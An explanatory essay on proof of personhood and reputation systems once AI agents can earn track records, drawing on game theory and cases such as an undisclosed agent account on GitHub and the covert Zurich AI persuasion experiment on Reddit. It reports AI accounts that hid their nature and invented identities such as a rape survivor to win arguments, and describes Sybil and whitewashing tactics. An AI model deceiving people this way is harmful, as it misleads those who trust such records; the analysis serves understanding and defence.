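# Proof of personhood and reputation systems when AI agents can earn cooperative track records

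## What do proof of personhood and reputation systems protect, and what do AI agents change?

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an online account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system. A reputation system turns an account's past conduct, and other people's ratings of it, into a score or status that others act on. Marketplaces, discussion forums, public bodies and blockchain projects use one or both to decide whom to let in, whom to trust and whose input to count. They need these tools because accounts are usually almost free to open, so the number of accounts on one side of a question is poor evidence of the number of people.

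A public consultation in the United States shows how much the two numbers can differ. In 2017, years before today's language models, the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, took comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Fake comments came from both sides, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A coalition of internet providers and trade groups paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments, for which contractors used real consumers' names without their consent. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million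 under fake names.

### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by controlling many identities, each called a Sybil. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* gave the problem its standard form by separating entities from identities. An entity is the actual party, which in the paper is a computer on a network. An identity is the lasting label that others see, such as a username or a cryptographic key. Other members of the network see only these labels. The networks Douceur had in mind stored copies of a file on several machines so that no single dishonest machine could destroy it. If three of those machines are really one machine using three names, the extra copies add no protection.

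Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, two identities can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as each solving a hard computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can still answer for ρ identities (rounded down), so the puzzle only caps the number of Sybils at the attacker's hardware advantage. This cap holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and create any number of Sybils.

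Vouching does not fix the scheme. If the system admits any newcomer for whom *q* existing members vouch, an attacker who gets *q* identities admitted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Also, if the honest members do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each separate group of *q* members. In a network with 10,000 honest members and a threshold of ten vouchers, an attacker with one ordinary computer could obtain 1,000 identities this way.

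Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically central authority, except under conditions that he thought no large system could meet. All members would need nearly equal resources and would have to test all newcomers simultaneously. The number of members required to vouch for a newcomer would also have to exceed the number of dishonest or faulty members in the whole system.

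The authority can be easy to overlook. A network that names each machine by its internet address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and Douceur warned that an unrelated change in how they do so could remove the protection unnoticed. His result also applies only to parties who know one another through messages alone. He left direct physical links out of the model because such a link already amounts to centrally supplied identification. Proof of personhood gets around this result by bringing in something scarce from the physical world. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, relies on each person having one body, which can be in only one place at a time. At his proposed "pseudonym parties", everyone who turns up gets one anonymous digital token, and anyone present can compare the published list of tokens with the number of people in the room. Somebody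 still has to organise the event, but attendees can catch an organiser who cheats.

### Three questions that systems blur

Whether an account stands for one person, how it will behave and how much say it should have are separate questions. An account can belong to one real person who is a fraudster. Five seller accounts with spotless records can all belong to one company. A skilled volunteer programmer may have no better claim than anyone else to decide how a community spends its money.

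Personhood credentials help services count each person only once. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and the holder must appear under a different pseudonym at each service, so that neither the services nor the issuer can link the person's activity, even if they collude. For example, a film service that offers one free month per person could check that a holder has not already had theirs, without learning anything else.

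In this literature, "person" means a human being, and personhood is simply the fact of being one. Identity in the everyday sense covers the attributes that tell people apart, such as name, nationality or education. Ford wants online voting to work without those attributes, because "one person, one vote" doesn't depend on them and people can lose, steal or buy them. A proof-of-personhood credential also doesn't predict how its holder will behave. It helps with conduct only indirectly, since a service that bans somebody can stop them from coming back under a new name.

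People judge how someone is likely to behave by their past conduct. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, uses "reputation" to mean the trust attached to an author, which summarises the author's track record, including how others reacted to it. Most online marketplaces use the same idea. On Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short remote jobs, client and worker give each other star ratings after each job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) describes how the platform combines the number and strength of a worker's reviews into a score that determines how high the worker's next bid appears on the client's screen. A soulbound token is a blockchain version of such a record that cannot be transferred from one account to another.

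The last question is how much say each participant gets. Contribution-based governance gives people votes, access or funds in proportion to their recorded work for a community. Wikipedia is a loose example, since the volunteers who do the work largely run it. The approach is attractive because people who have done the work probably know more about it and care more about the result. Ford objects that such volunteers select themselves, that first-comers and loud voices often dominate, and that nobody can hold them to account on behalf of the much larger public they govern. Other systems weight votes by money. On Steemit, a blockchain-based social network, users' votes count for more if they have staked more, and Prost points out that users can therefore buy influence.

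Problems arise when a system answers one of these questions with evidence that bears on another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives an example. One party registers identities A, B, C and D, and uses the first three to report good dealings with D. A stranger who looks up D sees what appear to be several satisfied customers. The rating rule is meant to predict behaviour by counting endorsers, but nobody has checked whether the endorsers are separate parties.

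### What AI agents change

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues tasks over many steps, using accounts, tools or money. Reid and colleagues describe its core cycle as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. A program that answers one question and stops has no such cycle. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can change or stop it. Reid and colleagues instead use the term "principal" for the party on whose authority the agent acts and to whom others ultimately attribute its actions. The operator and principal are usually the same party, but they can differ, as when a company operates an agent on a customer's behalf.

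Counting agents is harder than counting people because an operator can run a thousand copies of the same agent, each with its own context and behaving as a distinct participant. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that proof of personhood does not carry over to agents, which have no body to examine and which anyone can duplicate at almost no cost. It suggests tying uniqueness to a fingerprint of the model, a statement by the operator or a deposit of money. It adds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct from one another.

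One way capable software affects human institutions is by making it easy to produce work that used to show effort and goodwill. A job application that addresses the client's actual problem takes a person time to write, and in 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why this kind of effort can be informative. If the effort comes more easily to able workers, they will do more of it, and employers can infer ability from the result.

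Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether this held for coding jobs on Freelancer.com by scoring how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and among the workers they hired, a tailored proposal no longer predicted that the job would get done.

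Employers seem to have relied more on reputation once cover letters became easy to write. Cui and colleagues studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some workers a one-click tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and a callback rose by 22%. But reputation may not be a good substitute for the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything an employer could observe about a worker apart from the proposal and the price, including past reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. In their simulation of a market with no informative proposals, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

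It is less clear how much of that has happened. In the simulation, wages also fall by 5%, whereas Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or total hiring in the months after the launch, a result they call preliminary. But they expect the shift towards reputation to favour established workers over newcomers.

Both studies concern a writing aid. An agent can also do the job and reply politely to the client, for months and across many accounts, so track records may become easy to build too. The value of a good record as evidence then depends heavily on how hard it is to start again under a new name.

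The other change concerns accounts that belong to a verified person. Adler and colleagues' proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a human offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. Neither limitation stops someone from collecting a credential in person and then letting software use it. They acknowledge this with the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an AI agent and tells it to run a romance scam. A dating site that bans such handovers would have difficulty detecting one, because it happens after sign-up. They answer that one credential gives the scammer only one profile, while a useful scam might need hundreds. This answer depends on the service limiting how many accounts each credential can open. Without a limit, they expect "authentication farms" to appear, in which people verify themselves and pass the accounts on to AI.

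Without a personhood check, an attacker needs computing power but no human accomplices. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a single agent identity running in hundreds of copies at once, all presenting the same credential to inflate a vote or a rating. A personhood check forces the attacker to find real people and gain control of accounts they have opened, usually by paying them, a practice known as puppeteering. The strength of the check therefore depends largely on how much it costs to gain control of a real person's account.

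### One person's assistant, or a crowd of one

Using an AI agent is not in itself an attack. Someone who has an assistant list a bicycle for sale, answer enquiries and arrange a meeting is still one seller, and buyers lose nothing if the seller discloses the arrangement. Adler and colleagues would let such an assistant carry a credential showing that a real person stands behind it and will lose access if it misbehaves. They contrast this with a bidder who invents several rivals to make low offers in an auction, so that the owner thinks the item is worth little. The software could be identical in both cases. The difference is whether the other side knows how many people it is dealing with.

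For the same reason, a high ratio of agents to people proves little on its own. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to around 17,000 people, or nearly 90 each. They treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities, and it may be, but a person can also run 90 agents openly. The harm comes when a reader or a ranking formula counts those agents as 90 independent voices.

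Real disputes can fall between the two. The air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 comments against proposed clean-heat rules before its board voted seven to five to reject the rules. Canary Media reports that a consultant with industry ties had hired an advocacy software firm to deliver a large volume of emails. Such software can help residents express sincere opinions, which is ordinary assistance, or it can attach their names to opinions they never expressed. The regulator contacted roughly 175 of the senders to find out which had happened. Five replied, and three said they had sent nothing, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and the agency did not establish that AI had written them. It is now considering requiring commenters to verify that they are human, which would address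 the false names and leave residents free to use any writing help they liked.

Institutions therefore need to know which of the three protections still works once agents take part, for what purpose, and with what drawbacks. The drawbacks are easy to underestimate. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of around 850 million people without an official identity document, and a credential built on such documents would exclude them at first. Issuers would also gain power over who may take part in online life. Relying more heavily on track records disadvantages honest newcomers, who have none. A rule that rewards contribution gives influence to whoever can contribute the most, which could be a single operator with enough agents.

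## When does a good track record tell you anything?

Track records help people decide whom to trust in two ways. A record screens if it is harder for dishonest people to earn than for honest people, because holding one is then evidence of honesty. It deters if the holder would lose something they value by misbehaving, which can lead even a dishonest person to behave well. In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, Cabral (2005) distinguishes a buyer who believes that a seller is honest, as in screening, from one who only expects the seller to act honestly because cheating wouldn't be profitable, as in deterrence. AI agents can weaken both screening and deterrence, and proof of personhood does much more to restore deterrence.

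### Screening

Suppose 10% of applicants to a freelance marketplace are malicious. Of the honest applicants, 80% complete a clean record of fifty jobs, but only 5% of the malicious ones do, since most of them lose patience or get caught. Out of 1,000 applicants, 720 of the 900 honest ones and 5 of the 100 malicious ones end up with the record. A client who hires someone with the record therefore has about a 0.7% chance (5 in 725) of getting a malicious worker, compared with 10% for an applicant picked at random.

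This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *m* is the malicious share of applicants, *b* the proportion of malicious applicants who complete the record and *h* the proportion of honest ones who do, then the malicious share of record-holders is

*mb* / (*mb* + (1 − *m*)*h*).

Cabral likewise defines a seller's reputation as the probability buyers should assign to the seller being good after a given number of successes and failures. How much a client learns from the record depends on the ratio of *h* to *b*, which is 16 to 1 here. A longer record or a higher star rating helps only if it increases that ratio.

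Now suppose the malicious applicants use agents that do the jobs competently and never quit, so that 95% of them complete the record. The record then has 95 malicious holders and 720 honest ones, so about 12% of holders are malicious. Picking a holder is slightly worse than picking an applicant at random, because the malicious applicants finish more often than the honest ones. If honest applicants also used agents and reached 95%, the figure would be 10%, and a client would learn nothing from the record. The 95% is an assumption, and evidence from real communities is needed to show how close agents come to it.

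Accounts that are easy to open make a track record less informative in a different way, by raising *m*. If each malicious applicant opens 13 or 14 accounts while honest applicants open one each, about 60% of the accounts are malicious. If agents then complete the record for 95% of the malicious accounts, 64% of record-holders are malicious. If only 5% of the malicious accounts could complete it, the figure would be about 9%, even with the extra accounts. A rule of one account per person can lower the 64% only to 12%. To get back to 0.7%, the marketplace also needs a record that malicious applicants find hard to earn.

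### Why bad actors behave well for a while

The example assumes that a malicious applicant will do fifty honest jobs so that it can commit fraud later. Two 1982 papers on price wars explained why such patience can be rational.

A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open. If it does, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market, which is better for the chain in that town. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that fighting the first few rivals won't frighten off the rest if everyone is rational and fully informed. In the last town, there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share, and the last rival will open whatever happened earlier. The chain therefore has no reason to fight in the second-to-last town either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

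*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) added the assumption that rivals see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it gains from price wars. A "weak" chain, which would rather share, now has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even once would reveal that it is weak. Suppose a rival gains *b* if the chain shares and loses 1 − *b* if the chain fights. With *n* towns to go, the rival stays out if the probability that the chain is strong exceeds *b* to the power *n*. If *b* is one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong keeps rivals out while more than ten towns remain. A weak chain starts to share only in the last few towns, and at first only some of the time.

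Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern when rivals suspect that the chain may follow a simple fixed rule. They define a reputation as what others believe about a player's hidden characteristics. If others already know those characteristics for certain, past behaviour doesn't help them predict future behaviour. They also found that the more often a firm can use a reputation, the more the reputation is worth and the more the firm will pay to acquire it.

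The same logic applies to honesty. In Cabral's version, buyers think a seller may be the kind who always delivers working goods. A seller who would rather cut corners then makes an effort to pass for that kind, and tries harder as their reputation grows because they have more to lose. In the last period, they make no effort. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) used similar doubts to explain why people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested that model in the laboratory, and it appeared to predict behaviour well.

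A clean record is poor evidence of character in these games, because both types behave identically for most of the game. Kreps and Wilson's rivals learn nothing from an early price war, since a weak chain would have fought too. People dealing with an imitator are protected only while it still has something to lose. Sobel (1985) described when someone gains by exploiting a good reputation. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, call someone who does this a "traitor". In the file-sharing networks they simulated, long records made the problem worse, because a traitor with a long record could exploit many others before the record lost its value. They therefore proposed counting only recent behaviour.

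### What the holder stands to lose

Suppose a good record brings its holder an extra $10 a month, starting next month, and the holder values each month's income at 99% of the previous month's. The extra income is worth 10 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or $990. If a betrayal permanently destroys the record, the prospect of losing it will deter any betrayal that gains less than $990.

But the holder may be able to drop a bad name for a fresh one, which economists and computer scientists call whitewashing. If an equally good record under a new name costs $40 in total, a holder who cheats a client loses only $40, and any fraud that brings in more is profitable. In general, a record worth *V* that can be replaced at total cost *c* deters only cheating that gains less than the smaller of *V* and *c*, so raising *V* above *c* adds no deterrence.

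Cabral derives a similar condition for a seller who saves an amount *e* by delivering a dud. If starting again under a new name costs *A* in the next period, honesty is more profitable only if *A* is greater than *e*/δ, where δ is the discount factor (0.99 in the example above). The value of a good name doesn't appear in the condition because a seller who cheats gets it back.

The replacement cost includes fees, work and the income that the holder misses while rebuilding. A $10 fee and three months without the extra $10 a month come to about $40. Most of that is lost income, which an operator can avoid by having a second agent build a spare record while the first is still trading. The cost of switching then falls to the fee plus the cost of running the second agent.

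Deterrence also requires that victims can trace the betrayal and that someone cares about the penalty. If only half of frauds are detected, the average penalty in the example is $20. The calculation assumes that the operator cares about losing money. Whether an agent itself responds to sanctions is a separate question.

The betrayal must also seriously damage the record. On a site that averages ratings, a single one-star review after 199 five-star reviews leaves an average of 4.98. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) compares an AI agent that must restart under a new name after cheating with one that keeps its old name and a lower score. An agent with a well-developed record loses less by keeping the name. Other things equal, a system that preserves much of a cheater's record makes cheating more attractive.

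Gatta and colleagues also show that a better reputation can increase the temptation to cheat. Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the orders it handles and could steal 30% of their value. On $1,000 of orders, it gains $250 more by stealing than by staying honest. If its reputation improves and it handles $10,000, it gains $2,500 more, while a fixed replacement cost of $40 stays the same. Its future fees also grow, so the net effect depends on whether they grow faster than the immediate gain from stealing. Gatta and colleagues give conditions under which the immediate gain grows faster and temptation rises with reputation.

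Temptation can also vary from one encounter to the next, as it does in the model in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010). A seller who has been honest in a hundred $20 sales may never have faced the temptation of a $5,000 sale. Cabral finds a related problem in lending, where trust is harder to sustain if a borrower's returns fluctuate, even when the average return stays the same, because the borrower has to prefer repaying in bad periods too.

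### The price of free names

Whitewashing also harms people who never do it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper report about a woman who faked an eating disorder in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, was banished again and joined another. After a similar deception in a group for parents of premature babies, members began checking that everyone there really had a premature baby, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

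Friedman and Resnick used a model to calculate how large this cost must be. A large population plays a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free, and a cheat with a new name looks exactly like a genuine newcomer. After each round, a fixed share of players leave and newcomers take their places.

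With permanent names, players could cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and nobody would gain by cheating. When new names are free, a cheat can collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. The whole population could agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everybody. A more robust convention is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who cheat them some of the time. A player who cheats and changes names then has to go through this again.

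The loss from the dues grows with turnover. If a tenth of players leave each round, established players must cheat in a little under 60% of their encounters with newcomers, and the population loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring. If a quarter leave each round, it loses about 14%.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better than this when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.) Established players must do better than newcomers by enough that nobody wants to start again. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to take from newcomers. When an established player cheats a cooperating newcomer, the newcomer is worse off by 2 and the established player is better off by 1, so the pair loses only 1.

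As examples of dues in real communities, Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and traders of *Magic* cards who expect the person without a reputation to send their cards first. Feldman and colleagues proposed adjusting the dues by treating each stranger according to how previous strangers had behaved. In their simulations, this nearly eliminated whitewashing without an entry fee or a central registry. But honest newcomers still suffer when the strangers before them have cheated. Friedman and Resnick had considered waiving the dues after any round in which nobody misbehaved, but found that this hardly helps in a large population, because somebody nearly always misbehaves.

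An entry fee would let newcomers in without mistreating them, but the same fee is a heavier burden on the poor than on the rich. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, so full cooperation is worth 10 to each of them, and a given sum matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A fee large enough to stop wealthy players from cheating and re-entering would be worth more than 100 to a poor player, who would not pay that much to gain 10.

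### Names that people cannot replace

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a free name that its holder cannot replace. An issuer gives each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each social arena, such as a game server or a set of support groups. People can still use ordinary names, but others distrust those names, so using the special identifier commits a person to keeping it. Newcomers then pay neither dues nor a fee, and cooperation in the model returns to almost its full level.

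This works only if the issuer can recognise a person who has already had an identifier. Track records can't help, because a new name has none, so the issuer needs proof of personhood. Friedman and Resnick assumed that each applicant would have a digital key tied to their true identity. The issuer would check the key and then sign the new name without seeing it, as one could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer would know who had received an identifier but not which one. Adler and colleagues' personhood credentials follow the same plan.

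In the earlier example, a seller with such a name could no longer start over for $40. To return after a ban, they would need to use another real person's identity, so the deterrent rises with the price of that identity, up to the full $990. Friedman and Resnick recognised that someone might collect several identifiers this way, but they expected most people to be very reluctant to lend out their identities.

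A broad arena gives people more history to judge by and makes a bad reputation harder to escape. It also links activities that a person may want to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and children's toys, to use Friedman and Resnick's example. The separate pseudonyms in Adler and colleagues' design avoid such links, but they also let someone banned from one marketplace start afresh at the next.

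### When imitation does little harm

Good work is useful even if the person behind it has bad motives. A software fix that others have checked works just as well if a fraudster's agent wrote it, and a client who can test a delivery before paying has less need to know who made it. In the reputation games, imitation benefits other people for a while, because a seller pretending to be honest has to deliver working goods. The danger comes when a good record gives its holder further powers, such as control of shared funds or the right to approve changes that nobody else reviews.

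A record also remains safe to trust if it costs more to build than a betrayal would yield. Nobody would spend $500 building a record to steal $300. Agents can weaken this protection by making the work cheaper. Earnings from the work also offset its cost, so an operator whose agent earns more than it spends on fifty paid jobs makes money while building the record.

Institutions can therefore keep relying on records if they limit what a record gives access to. If a good record costs $40 to replace, a marketplace can safely trust its holder with orders from which they could steal less than $40. That limit has to cover all open orders combined, because an agent could cheat a hundred clients before the first complaint appears. If the holder could steal $500 from an order, the marketplace could also require a bond, which is a deposit the holder loses by misbehaving. The bond would have to be more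 than $460. Gatta and colleagues point out that bonds tie up honest agents' money too, which makes honest business less profitable. A bond also requires somebody with the authority to decide that the holder has misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick therefore thought a plain entry fee had an advantage on the internet, where many people distrust such authorities.

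## Can AI agents already earn convincing records among people?

The 95% completion rate in the freelance example was an assumption. How close real agents come to it depends on whether people accept their work and whether anyone notices who is doing it. Much of the evidence comes from open-source software projects, where volunteers review strangers' code, and from a covert experiment on a debating forum.

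### A newcomer on GitHub

On 1 February 2026, somebody opened an account called Kai Gritun on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Within about two weeks, the account had proposed 103 code changes (pull requests) to 95 projects. Twenty-two of those projects had accepted at least one, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Its accepted and pending changes included work on software that many other programs depend on, such as a development kit from the internet company Cloudflare.

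An AI agent ran a GitHub account whose profile did not disclose that it was an AI. Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database called PouchDB, found out only because the agent emailed him to offer its help and described itself as autonomous. As a human newcomer might, it cited at least six accepted pull requests on the agent software OpenClaw and offered to start with small tasks to prove its quality.

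The record was genuine, in that human reviewers had passed the changes and CSO Online describes the activity as non-malicious. But it was selective. The other 73 projects had accepted nothing by then, although some may still have been deciding, and the email to Lawson mentioned only successes. An agent can easily try another hundred projects after most of the first 95 turn it away, when a person might give up. Without an acceptance rate for human newcomers, it is hard to say whether 22 out of 95 is a good result.

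Lawson works for Socket, which sells security tools to software developers and so has a commercial interest in warnings like this one. Socket called the agent's activity "reputation farming", meaning that the agent was deliberately building a record to look trustworthy. Its evidence was that Kai Gritun also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, but that fits an ordinary freelancer looking for customers just as well as it fits an attacker. Socket considered the agent's intentions "almost beside the point" and was more worried that someone else could use the same method to prepare an attack.

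Socket compared the case to the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A contributor known as Jia Tan spent years earning the project's trust and then, in 2024, added a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that run the software. Socket argues that agents could now build the same reputation far faster. Kai Gritun's record doesn't show this, because it was much weaker than Jia Tan's. Jia Tan had become a maintainer who could publish new versions, while other people still had to approve Kai Gritun's changes. An agent can clearly speed up the early stage, in which a stranger becomes known and gets some work accepted. It is still unknown whether an agent can also speed up the later stage, in which maintainers hand over control.

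Many agents also fail at the early stage. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), maintainers describe a flood of AI-written security reports that lack specific details and identify no real flaws. An agent that sends such reports earns no standing, but it uses up the time volunteers need to judge other newcomers carefully.

### The ChangeMyView experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich collected more systematic evidence from people who didn't know they were in an experiment. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate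 Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how they randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a model they had trained on past comments that won deltas.

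For each post, the system wrote sixteen replies, and an AI judge chose one through pairwise knockout rounds. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content before it went up, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. The accounts were therefore only partly automated, and they used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
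|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised comments did better than about 99% of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. But they did barely better than the generic ones, so there is little sign that knowing about the poster helped. The results held up when the researchers controlled for timing to check whether the AI had won simply by replying quickly.

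These percentages probably overstate how often the comments succeeded. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts when they wrote the draft, but they excluded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478. People who gave a delta may have been more likely to leave their post up. Across all 1,783 comments, the success rate was 7.7%, lower than in any of the three conditions but still nearly three times the human rate in the draft. That comparison is also between ordinary human comments and AI comments that were each the best of sixteen.

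Some of the success may have come from lying. The accounts claimed to be, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) labelled 1,532 of the comments with a language model and had people check samples of the labels. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. Nearly all the comments appealed to some kind of authority, while earlier studies found that most human replies on the forum do not. Nobody has tested how many deltas the accounts would have won without the invented identities. A delta shows only that a comment changed somebody's mind, so readers can't tell from an account's deltas whether its stories are true.

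The accounts also built up more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's general measure of reputation. Their individual records were modest, however. Jaidka and Ahmed report 6 to 12 deltas per account, and the draft used "expert" only for users who had already earned at least 30. An ordinary reader would have taken these accounts for active and fairly persuasive members, but not leading figures on the forum.

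Reddit's automated spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the account holder, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The other 13 were still active when the moderators revealed the experiment. It is unclear what triggered the filters, but they may have reacted to how the accounts were opened or used, in which case they would also miss an AI that posts from an ordinary person's account. The researchers wrote that no user ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

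### Why the researchers did not publish

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers did not ask its users or moderators for permission. The moderators revealed the experiment in a post, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), and objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and profiled them from their old comments. They also complained that the ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

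In their instructions for the profiling, the researchers also falsely told the AI model that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

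The researchers replied that people would not have behaved naturally if they had known about the AI, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the study was valuable and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer then announced that the company would make formal legal demands, and the university said the researchers had decided not to publish.

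The moderators thought the experiment unnecessary because OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. That design can't show whether an AI account would escape notice among real users, which is the finding that matters most for reputation systems. But the covert experiment did harm that getting individual users' consent would not have prevented. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asking whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Once members know that some good records belong to hidden AI accounts, they have reason to doubt honest members' records too.

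### Rankings earned in the open

AI systems have also earned high rankings under their own names. Companies use HackerOne to pay outside researchers to find security flaws, and the platform ranks the researchers by points for valid reports. In June 2025, the security company XBOW announced that its AI system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW's staff had checked the reports before submitting them because HackerOne's rules on automated tools required it. HackerOne later began ranking companies such as XBOW separately from individual researchers.

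Separate rankings make sense because people used the leaderboard for two purposes. A company that wants its flaws found can pay for each valid report, regardless of who wrote it. An individual researcher may want to show an employer how they compare with their peers, but software that tests hundreds of websites at once can push every person down the list without any of them getting worse at the job.

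Forecasting tournaments are harder to game than a debating forum because they score entrants' predictions against what later happens. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants. Metaculus also holds tournaments only for bots. A high score in such a contest is good evidence of skill, however the entrant achieved it. It is much weaker evidence that the operator would give a client an honest forecast when a misleading one paid better.

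### What a ready-made record costs

An operator who doesn't want to spend months earning a record can start by buying accounts and endorsements. Most large platforms verify new users by sending a code to a phone number, and sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive that code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks these fees. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number, $0.26 with an American one and $0.10 with a British one.

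The high Japanese price protects only services that show where a number comes from, such as WhatsApp and Telegram, where someone who wants to pass for a local has to buy a local number. The researchers found that in the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. On Facebook, by contrast, an account opened with a cheap Russian number can post about American politics without most readers noticing where the number is from.

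A verified account can cost more than the advertised price, because not every purchase works. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time, so a buyer would need almost five attempts per account on average. Another seller's worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used real SIM cards, which platforms struggle to distinguish from ordinary customers' cards.

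Prices can also overstate an attacker's costs, because one SIM card can verify several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) gives an example using older prices for Google accounts. A SIM card costs at least 14 cents and can serve about five accounts, while an email address and a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) add about half a cent per account. An honest user who needs one account pays about 14.6 cents. On the same figures, an attacker who uses the card for five accounts pays about 3.4 cents per account. Raising the price of SIM cards increases the attacker's cost per account, but it increases the honest user's by more.

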